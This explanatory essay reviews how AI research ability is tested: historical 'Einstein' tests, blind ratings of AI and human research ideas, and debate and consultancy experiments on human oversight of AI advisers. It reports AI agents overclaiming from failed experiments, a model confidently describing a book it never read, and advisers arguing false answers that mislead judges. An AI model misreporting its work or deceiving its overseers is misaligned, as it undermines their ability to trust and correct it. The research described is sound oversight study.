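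The full study uses recent AI research instead of landmarks. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from the ICLR 2025 conference into problem statements that left out the solution. Other models then proposed solutions without searching for information, and revised them after criticism. These models' training data ended before the submission deadline, so they shouldn't have seen the papers. According to an AI judge, they solved more than 70% of the problems but matched the published solution on less than 19%.

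Mishra and colleagues take the low match rate as a sign that the models solved the problems instead of remembering the answers. This is plausible, but the 70% still depends on a judge's opinion of proposals that the study didn't carry out. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models that wrote and criticised the solutions. As a check, 20 human researchers compared AI solutions with published ones without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference about which solved the problem, they chose the AI solution in 73.5% of comparisons. That is encouraging for the models, but many plausible ideas fail when someone tries them, and the published solutions had already been tried and had worked. The models did worst where the solution required borrowing an idea from a distant field, as many famous discoveries did.

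Famous discoveries are also difficult to disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a language model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival accounts, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, asking which was the reinterpretation. The model's accuracy was 87% with the real names and 48%, about what guessing would give, with meaningless labels in their place. It got the relativity pair right every time, even with the meaningless labels, so it probably recognised the equations.

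The same experiment suggests that removing the names takes away meaning the model needs, as well as clues to the answer. Two of the five cases were constructed for the study, so the model couldn't have read their history, yet its accuracy on these still fell from 83% to 25% without the names. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 trials per condition. A physicist would also struggle with a paper in which "mass" and "light" had been replaced by "A" and "B". Failure on a disguised problem may therefore be weak evidence that the model couldn't have made the discovery.

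### Hints, graders and small libraries

Testers who know the answer can give it away by accident. One suggestion for the special relativity version of the Einstein Test is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is one of the theory's most surprising consequences, and nobody measured it until decades after Einstein published the theory in 1905. A system asked to explain it would learn from the prompt that time is not the same for everyone.

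Even a neutral question reveals which problem is worth working on. A physicist in 1911 could have worked on Mercury's orbit, the newly discovered superconductors, the structure of the atom or many problems that are still unsolved. If testers ask for a better theory of gravity, they reveal that one is within reach. Einstein worked for years without knowing that. Testers could reduce this help by giving the system a long list of problems from the period, including ones that led nowhere, and letting it choose.

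Graders who know the answer tend to recognise it in vague remarks. Suppose each answer has a 0.5% chance of containing a sentence that sounds like "gravity and acceleration are the same". Among 1,000 answers, about five will contain such a sentence, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If a researcher reads them all and publishes only the best, the system will seem to have rediscovered Einstein's idea.

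A stricter grader would make the system choose one theory and calculate something with it. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity gives about 1.75, and the eclipse measurements favoured that value. An answer saying only that gravity bends light would fit both values. Calculations also help when two theories look different but make the same predictions, as Werner Heisenberg's and Erwin Schrödinger's versions of quantum mechanics do. A grader looking for Heisenberg's matrices might have marked Schrödinger's version wrong.

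Failure is even harder to interpret than success, because historical models are weak. Old text exists only on paper, and the software that transcribes it makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The subject matter and language of the training text are also problems. Harvard's library books make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text, and Royal Society papers make up 0.13%. The text is in English, while much of the physics that Einstein read was in German.

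In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody would expect a model of that ability to discover general relativity, even if it were trained on modern text. For now, therefore, we would learn almost nothing if the historical model failed, although a clean success would be startling evidence.

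### Tests of doubt

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks most tests reward the wrong ability. In *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 essay, he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He fears that AI systems are becoming the same kind of student. His example of a breakthrough is Copernicus proposing that the earth goes round the sun when every authority said otherwise.

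Wolf wants tests of whether models can challenge what they learned in training, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that open new research. He suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He isn't impressed by "move 37", a famously surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that he considers inventing a game like Go the bigger challenge.

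*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy pilot close to what Wolf asked for. In the pilot, simply prompting a model did not reliably turn up research problems. The pilot tested only one prompting strategy on one family of models, and the paper makes no claim about what language models could do in principle. It proposes using software to search thousands of papers for conflicting claims and untested assumptions, and a language model to turn the results into questions.

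A test of doubt also has to penalise doubting the wrong things, because most challenges to textbooks are mistaken. If five of 100 claims from science textbooks of 1910 later turned out to be false, a model that questioned all 100 would catch the five but raise 95 false alarms. A model that questioned eight and caught four of the five would be far more useful. Researchers could give such a list to a model with a training cutoff of 1910. The list could include the fixed positions of the continents, which geologists later abandoned, and the conservation of energy, which physicists kept. This would measure whether the model doubts the right claims, without a judge having to rate how bold or original its doubts sound.

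### Can a language model make the leap?

Zahavy thinks language models would fail Hassabis's test no matter how much old text they had. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples, *deduction* works out what follows from premises, and *abduction* proposes a new idea that would explain something puzzling. He grants that AI systems are very good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they lack the mechanism for abduction.

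His case begins with physics before general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies of different composition fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and adding Vulcan would have been easier than replacing the theory of space and time.

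According to Zahavy, Einstein got past this by imagining physical experience. He pictured a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects released inside would seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. A language model has never fallen or felt its own weight, so Zahavy expects that it can manipulate the words but can't take this step. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results. He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and might even have avoided the mathematical error that delayed Einstein by two years.

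That concession weakens the case against Hassabis's version of the test, since Einstein had published the key assumption by 1911. One reply to the claim that nothing in the data called for a new theory is that Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system searching the literature could spot such contradictions. It would then have a reason to look for a new theory, but it still wouldn't know which one.

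Some great leaps were made when there was already data that existing theory couldn't explain. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses Zahavy's argument using the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. Classical theory wrongly implied that a hot body would give off infinite energy at high frequencies, so a system that learns from errors would have had a very large error to learn from.

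Invented worlds allow a more direct check of whether models can propose new kinds of law. *Unsatz* (2026) reports tests of nine language models in 80 such worlds. In each world, the model buys experiments and must work out a hidden law without being told its form. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven each solved between 17 and 24. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't form explanatory hypotheses at all.

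The failures give Zahavy some support. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the model had already collected enough data to pass the final test if it had been given the form of the right law. Better data rarely helped a model with the wrong idea. When researchers refitted programs from failed attempts to data from the experiments Astra had run in worlds it solved, only 11 of 197 passed. Proposing the right kind of law therefore seems to be the main difficulty, though newer models are getting better at it. An important difference from Einstein's situation is that a wrong theory in the invented worlds soon makes wrong predictions.

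A model that fails to come up with general relativity has fallen short of Einstein, but it may still be ahead of the average physics professor. Thousands of physicists knew from their own bodies what falling felt like, and only one of them thought of the theory. Looking for another planet to explain Mercury's anomaly was sensible, because Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the anomaly, had earlier predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

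### A book the models hadn't read

Most insights in history or biography can't be checked with an equation. One small test uses *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 copies and has apparently never been digitised. The tester bought a second-hand copy and asked GPT-5.6 Sol about Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The model called the description "slightly generous" and attributed this to Winterbottom's admiration for Fry. It had found some of Fry's cricket records online, but it had no access to the book, and its answer didn't mention this. According to the tester, its account of the passage was almost entirely wrong.

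Nobody could work out Winterbottom's view of Fry's cricket by reasoning, because it depends on what one author happened to write. This makes it different from a withheld insight like general relativity, although it might look like a humanities version of one. The right answer was "I haven't read it", so the question tests whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Asking for epistemic humility barely helped. At one reasoning setting the model's answer acknowledged that it couldn't see the book, but at the others its answers mostly just became more tentative.

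The book could still be used to test insight. Someone could give the system the letters and school records Winterbottom used, ask what kind of headmaster Fry was and why his career went as it did, and compare the answer with the book. This would show whether the system can reach a biographer's interpretation, though where they differed, Winterbottom might be wrong. The tester has kept the relevant passage secret so that he can use it on later models. That protects the test from leakage, but others have to trust his grading unless they find a copy of the book.

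### Matching the past

A system that passed an Einstein test would have matched the best physicist of 1915 and outdone the many others who had the same evidence but did not arrive at general relativity. Physicists today already know the theory, so they would learn nothing new about gravity from the system. The same limit applies to every test whose answer people already know.

Passing such a test could still be indirect evidence about how a system compares with today's experts. A system that rediscovered twenty breakthroughs from different centuries, each within a day, would have an ability that no living scientist has shown. But there would be no fair human baseline, because all fully trained physicists have heard of relativity. And committees can choose only from problems that someone eventually solved, while the questions that today's experts can't resolve may be harder or may have no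 neat answer.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that if systems kept finding simple laws in invented worlds and rediscovering old theories, but produced nothing comparable in current physics, the obstacle might lie in physics. The remaining theories could be too complicated to find or too hard to test. In a forward-looking version of the Einstein Test, a system that has passed the test on old breakthroughs gets all of today's knowledge and has to find a new one, so experts would not know the answer in advance.

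## Expert ratings of AI and human work, and what happens when the ideas are tried

When an AI system proposes something new, such as a method for making language models less biased, testers have no known correct answer to compare it with. They can ask specialists to review the proposal or have someone carry it out. A review takes about half an hour, while trying a single idea can take more than a hundred hours. Most comparisons of AI and human ideas therefore rely on expert opinions, which are useful only if the ideas experts like tend to work.

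### How a blind comparison works

This line of research began with *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared ideas from researchers who study language models with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts might prefer one side's ideas for reasons unrelated to quality, such as topic or writing style, so most of the study's design was meant to control for these.

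Each of 49 researchers chose one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic. All the ideas had to be about prompting (how to word requests to a model), because such ideas take few resources to test. The researchers and the AI system filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in a common style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

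Next, 79 specialists scored the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality, and gave reasons for each score. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution. Each reviewer received at least one human idea and one AI idea, so a harsh reviewer would lower the scores of both kinds. Each idea had two to four reviewers, for a total of 298 reviews.

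Having several judges per idea also lets researchers test whether the judges agree. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, took the ideas that one half ranked in the top or bottom quarter, and checked whether the other half agreed on which were better and which were worse. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at one major AI conference and 71.9% at another.

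Even when judges disagree this much about single ideas, averages over a hundred reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas. But averaging only cancels out the judges' individual quirks, so if most of them overrate the same kind of proposal, its average rating will be too high.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
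|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could easily have been due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only very weakly with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

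The expert baseline was weaker than it sounds, because the researchers generally didn't submit their best ideas. Each of the 49 researchers wrote one idea, in five and a half hours on average. Of these, 37 thought it up for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and sent reviewers those that ranked highest in a tournament. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, therefore describes the result as a comparison of two procedures for generating and selecting ideas. The ability to write thousands of ideas and discard most of them is a real advantage, but the study doesn't show that the system's best ideas beat an expert's best.

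### When researchers tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had people carry out the ideas. Each of 43 researchers chose topics they knew and received a random idea from one of those topics, without being told whether a person or the AI system had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers then rated the papers blind.

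| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept their scores on three scales and lost about 0.6 points on the fourth, the overall score. The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every scale, and their fall was significantly larger than the human ideas' on all four. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only suggests that the human ideas were better. When each idea gets one average score, the human ideas' final lead isn't significant on any scale. It is significant on three of the four when every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

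The order changed mainly because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the idea will work. One wrote that an AI idea's success was hard to predict, then judged it as if the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and one marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it was hardly better than simply prompting the model to be empathetic. They also noticed faults that reviewers of the proposals had mostly missed, such as high computing costs and a lack of comparisons with earlier methods.

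Reviewers can also credit a proposal for planned work that is never done. One AI idea included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate a model's answers, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that there had been no human evaluation. Researchers replaced human raters with AI judges in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six projects, the ratings of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

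Luck in the first ratings probably accounts for a small part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the whole sets they came from averaged about 5.5. If the extra half point came from unusually generous reviewers, it would tend to disappear on any second rating, whether or not anyone had tried the ideas. The fall was 1.88 points, so losing that half point would explain only about a quarter of it.

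The first ratings also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between the first and second overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The correlation for excitement among the AI ideas was −0.32, but with only 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to stand out from chance, so this isn't good evidence that exciting ideas do worse. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes such correlations towards zero. Still, choosing between these ideas by their first ratings would apparently have worked little better than choosing at random.

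These were all ideas about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Repeating the study with newer models would take thousands of hours of expert work. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a design that needs less expert time. Software tries each idea and writes a short research note, and an AI judge compares the notes. The researchers checked the judge against 50 human experts. Researchers can test many more ideas this way, though a good idea can fail because the software carried it out badly.

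### Accepting or rejecting solutions

An average rating of 5.6 out of 10 is hard to interpret. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking for a decision instead of a score. A lead expert sends out tasks and accepts or rejects the solutions, following written guidelines. Each task goes at random to either another expert or an AI system, and the lead expert doesn't know that an AI system is involved. If the AI system's acceptance rate is much higher than the other experts' rate, its performance counts as superhuman.

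They give the example of a leading laboratory that sends specimens to another laboratory and checks the results it gets back. Suppose it accepts 80 of 100 results from the machine and 70 of 100 from the human analyst. The machine's lead is only about 1.6 standard errors. At the same percentages, a lead of two standard errors would require about 150 specimens each.

The lead expert must be able to check the solutions, however long that takes, but she doesn't have to be able to solve the tasks herself. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, passed this kind of check when biologists compared its predictions with shapes determined by experiment. If the lead expert instead checks solutions against what her field believes, she will reject correct ones wherever the field is wrong. Any score for agreement with experts has the same limit. Saralajew and colleagues suggest mixing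 in some tasks with known solutions to check that the lead expert is following the guidelines. This would reveal careless judging, but it would reveal mistaken beliefs only if the known solutions happened to contradict them.

They also designed a version that tests explanations. Each task is a picture of a numeral made of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. The lead expert has a slight colour deficiency, so she can find the numeral, but only slowly. Each solution names the numeral and, in one round, also highlights it. If she correctly accepts more solutions within a few seconds when she sees the highlighting, the explanation has helped her. The 2023 paper proposes the experiment, which had not yet been run.

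### Rating explanations in medicine and ethics

Most studies of explanations ask people to rate them. Cabral and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and hospital doctors the same 20 cases and scored their written answers on a ten-point scale that doctors use to rate how well colleagues document their reasoning. GPT-4's median score was 10, compared with 9 for senior doctors and 8 for trainees. Yet GPT-4's answers contained incorrect reasoning more often than the trainees' did, so a high score on this scale doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is right. In a later study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, so the scale can barely show whether newer models reason better.

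Ethical advice has no equivalent of a diagnosis to check it against. Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public to rate advice on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice to be slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Even the ratings of correctness were opinions, so the study shows that people like GPT-4o's advice at least as much as a professional's. It didn't test whether people who follow the advice make better decisions.

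### Can judges tell, and does it matter?

Rewriting ideas in a common style removes some clues to who wrote them but leaves others. In the 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged about 1,190 words and the human ideas about 900. Among the AI ideas that researchers later carried out, three had titles beginning with "Adaptive" and two proposed some kind of "pivot prompting". A reviewer who saw several of these could have started to guess that an AI wrote them, even though experts had done no better than chance at this in the small test.

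Researchers can ask every judge to guess whether an AI wrote each document, then check whether judges who suspect an AI author give lower scores. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI proposals with papers from 2026, asks its reviewers for both a guess and a rating. A link between the two would still be hard to interpret, because a judge who thinks a text is bad may decide for that reason that an AI wrote it.

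Some judges can't rate ideas without knowing whose they are. In the survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rate the novelty, feasibility and likely truth of hypotheses, some written by AI and some rephrased from the scientists' own papers. They know the subject better than almost any outside reviewer would, but a scientist will usually recognise her own hypothesis even when it is reworded, and she has had years to become convinced of it.

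Whether judges know which work is AI-written matters because people rate the same text differently when they think an AI system wrote it. Reis and colleagues (2024) showed people identical medical advice under different labels. Readers found it less reliable and less empathetic when the label said that an AI system had written it, or that a doctor had written it with AI. Those readers were not experts, and the effect on a specialist reviewing a research paper could be larger or smaller. A narrow win for the human side is still weak evidence when judges know which work is AI-written, because the labels alone could have produced it. A win for the AI side under the same conditions is stronger evidence than it looks, since the labels probably lowered its ratings.

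### Research questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave up blinding to get better-informed judges. They consider ordinary peer review a weak test. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

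They instead took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but hadn't published, so the answers weren't online or in any model's training text. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

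They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept".

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Both reviewers said the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But when small tests on artificial or hand-picked data went badly, the agents dropped those hypotheses, moved to less interesting ones, and wrote up the failures as findings. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

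The design put the agents at a disadvantage in several ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. No human team attempted either question in six days, so there was no matching expert baseline. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But I doubt that bias explains scores this low. The reviewers' complaints are specific, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same ones. When the team reran the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a realistic dataset.

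Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, and the team plans to try more questions and newer models. Still, the result helps explain why AI ideas can look better before anyone tries them. These agents' first ideas were respectable by expert standards, but the agents lacked the judgment to rescue a good idea after a bad result.

### Methods compared by what they achieve

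*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI and human ideas by their measured results. The task was to train a small language model out of a bad habit, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each of ten habits, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

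The human side was 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to write down each method and submitted 30 methods for seven of the habits. The team then carried out the methods and scored them by the same rules.

A method's score on each test is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on three to five tests. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 90% on another would get √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60%. If it made no progress on a third test, its overall score would be zero. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

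The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven habits, and took an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human method scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

Chen and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their methods without seeing any results, so they couldn't fix a method that failed one of the four tests, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, it is partly luck. The strongest researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than these 28. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the agents' model, though the team has published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

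Part of the winning methods' advantage may exist only on the tests they were tuned to. The team also checked some methods with an audit, in which another AI system holds conversations designed to provoke the bad habit and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. For lying, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7, so using the winner instead of the mid-ranked method made no detectable difference to how the model behaved in conversation. For another habit, obeying instructions hidden in a document, the mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement.

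The team also tested whether human ideas were useful as starting points. It gave each of 30 new groups of agents a human method to develop and let another 30 groups choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Both had read the same survey of earlier research, so the agents still depended on human work, but they apparently didn't need a person to tell them where to begin.

Novelty was a poor predictor of results here too. In two extra runs, the agents could try only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On the audit, the resulting method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary run. The method for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was worse than the one from the ordinary run and barely improved on the untrained model.

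Claude Opus 4.8 produced both these successes and the two rejected papers. An agent that gets a score every half hour can find out that an idea is bad by trying it, so poor judgment does little harm. In the open-ended projects, the model had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer and when to give up on an approach. A fairer comparison on the measured tasks would let researchers see their scores and revise their methods as often as the agents do. That would be expensive, since the team paid its researchers $150 an hour and an agent costs about $4.

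## Whether people can judge reasoning better than their own

Specialists' ratings of research proposals barely predicted which ideas would work. But nobody knew the outcomes when the specialists rated them, so it is hard to say whether they judged badly or faced an impossible task. Other researchers test judges more directly, with questions whose answers the researchers already know. They pair a judge with an adviser who knows more, let the adviser argue, and compare how often the judge is right with and without the adviser. The judge is in the position of Goldman's novice, except that the researchers can check whether she believed the right expert.

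Most of these experiments use one of two arrangements. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In *debate*, two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

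### A story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and gave the advisers more knowledge than the judge by showing the stories only to the advisers. For each question, the judge saw two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and they argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, so the judge knew those words were in it but not what came before or after them.

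People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories without a time limit got 89% on a broader set of hard questions, so a short debate helped nearly as much as reading the story.

Advisers argued for the wrong answer in half of the consultancies, and judges didn't know which ones. Judges who chose the wrong answer had most often failed to get the adviser to quote the key passage. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote it. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked weak quotations. The researchers were surprised that letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't make them more accurate.

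Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. An AI judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with a more persuasive single adviser. Persuasive skill therefore seems to improve a judge's accuracy only when both sides have it.

Debate had done less well in earlier experiments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used hidden stories. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When AI systems argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate was no better than consultancy. A debate can only expose a mistake if one side attacks it, and the judges gave the AI debaters only 1.6 out of 5 for how well they engaged with their opponents' arguments, compared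 with 2.5 for the human debaters.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from judging arguments and how much from learning facts about the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined this using nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave moderately weaker judges little or no advantage. It made both the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters less accurate. The 88% in Khan and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to the debaters passing on parts of the story than to judges recognising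 the better reasoning.

### Claims people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on Covid-19, a subject on which people have strong prior opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The study used 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views of the disease and half had sceptical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources they could cite.

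Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

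The table shows how often human judges were right in each study.

| Study | Alone, then with one adviser | Alone, then after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | no figure, then 74% | no figure, then 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI advisers | no figure, then 80% | no figure, then 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, then 78% | 60%, then 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4%, then 60.0% | 63.2%, then 70.1% |
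| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, then 48.8% | 41.3%, then 57.6% |

In the two newer studies, the single adviser didn't help. Debate helped in both, but its lead in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the group that read debates happened to start well below 50% and would have improved just by guessing again. The percentages fit 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after it, from 92 judges. Guessing would give about 46, and 53 is only about one and a half standard errors above that. The result is more convincing when Carro and colleagues add the judges from another of their experiments, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups. Accuracy was then 61.3%.

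Group votes were more accurate than individual judgments. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes, which were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In groups that discussed the debate, individual accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Advice from a single adviser, called consultancy, lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and seemed to help the sceptics slightly. It also left judges overconfident. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

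### One debate, and what a judge could check

In one question, Carro and colleagues asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concentrated on exploratory research. One copy of Claude had to argue that the policy restricted a market, which the researchers count as the true answer. The other had to argue that it concentrated on research, and to stay consistent with a larger falsehood, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

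A judge who remembers Concorde, the airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, can reject the false story at once. A judge who doesn't has much less evidence than the judges in the hidden-story experiments, because the debate has no source text and no software to mark genuine quotations. She can tell from the debate only what Goldman's novice could, such as whether a debater contradicts himself or ignores a good objection.

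For some judges, the researchers changed the question after the debate, asking, for example, whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer, so this is a small transfer test. Accuracy on the changed questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The difference could easily be luck, though judges who answered the question they had seen debated scored almost the same as those given a changed one.

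A well-informed judge could quibble even with the "known" answer. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but Concorde didn't carry paying passengers until 1976, so the judge could doubt that there was an existing market to restrict. Carro and colleagues say they wrote the statements themselves and that no specialists checked them. A few debatable answers wouldn't explain the overall results, but a judge can lose marks for knowing more than the people who wrote the test.

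### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy does badly in these comparisons partly because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. People would stop consulting a doctor who was wrong that often. Rahman and colleagues' results can be split by whether the adviser argued for the right answer.

| The single adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
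|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A true argument raised the judges' accuracy by 22 points and a false one lowered it by about 24, so bad advice swayed them about as much as good advice did.

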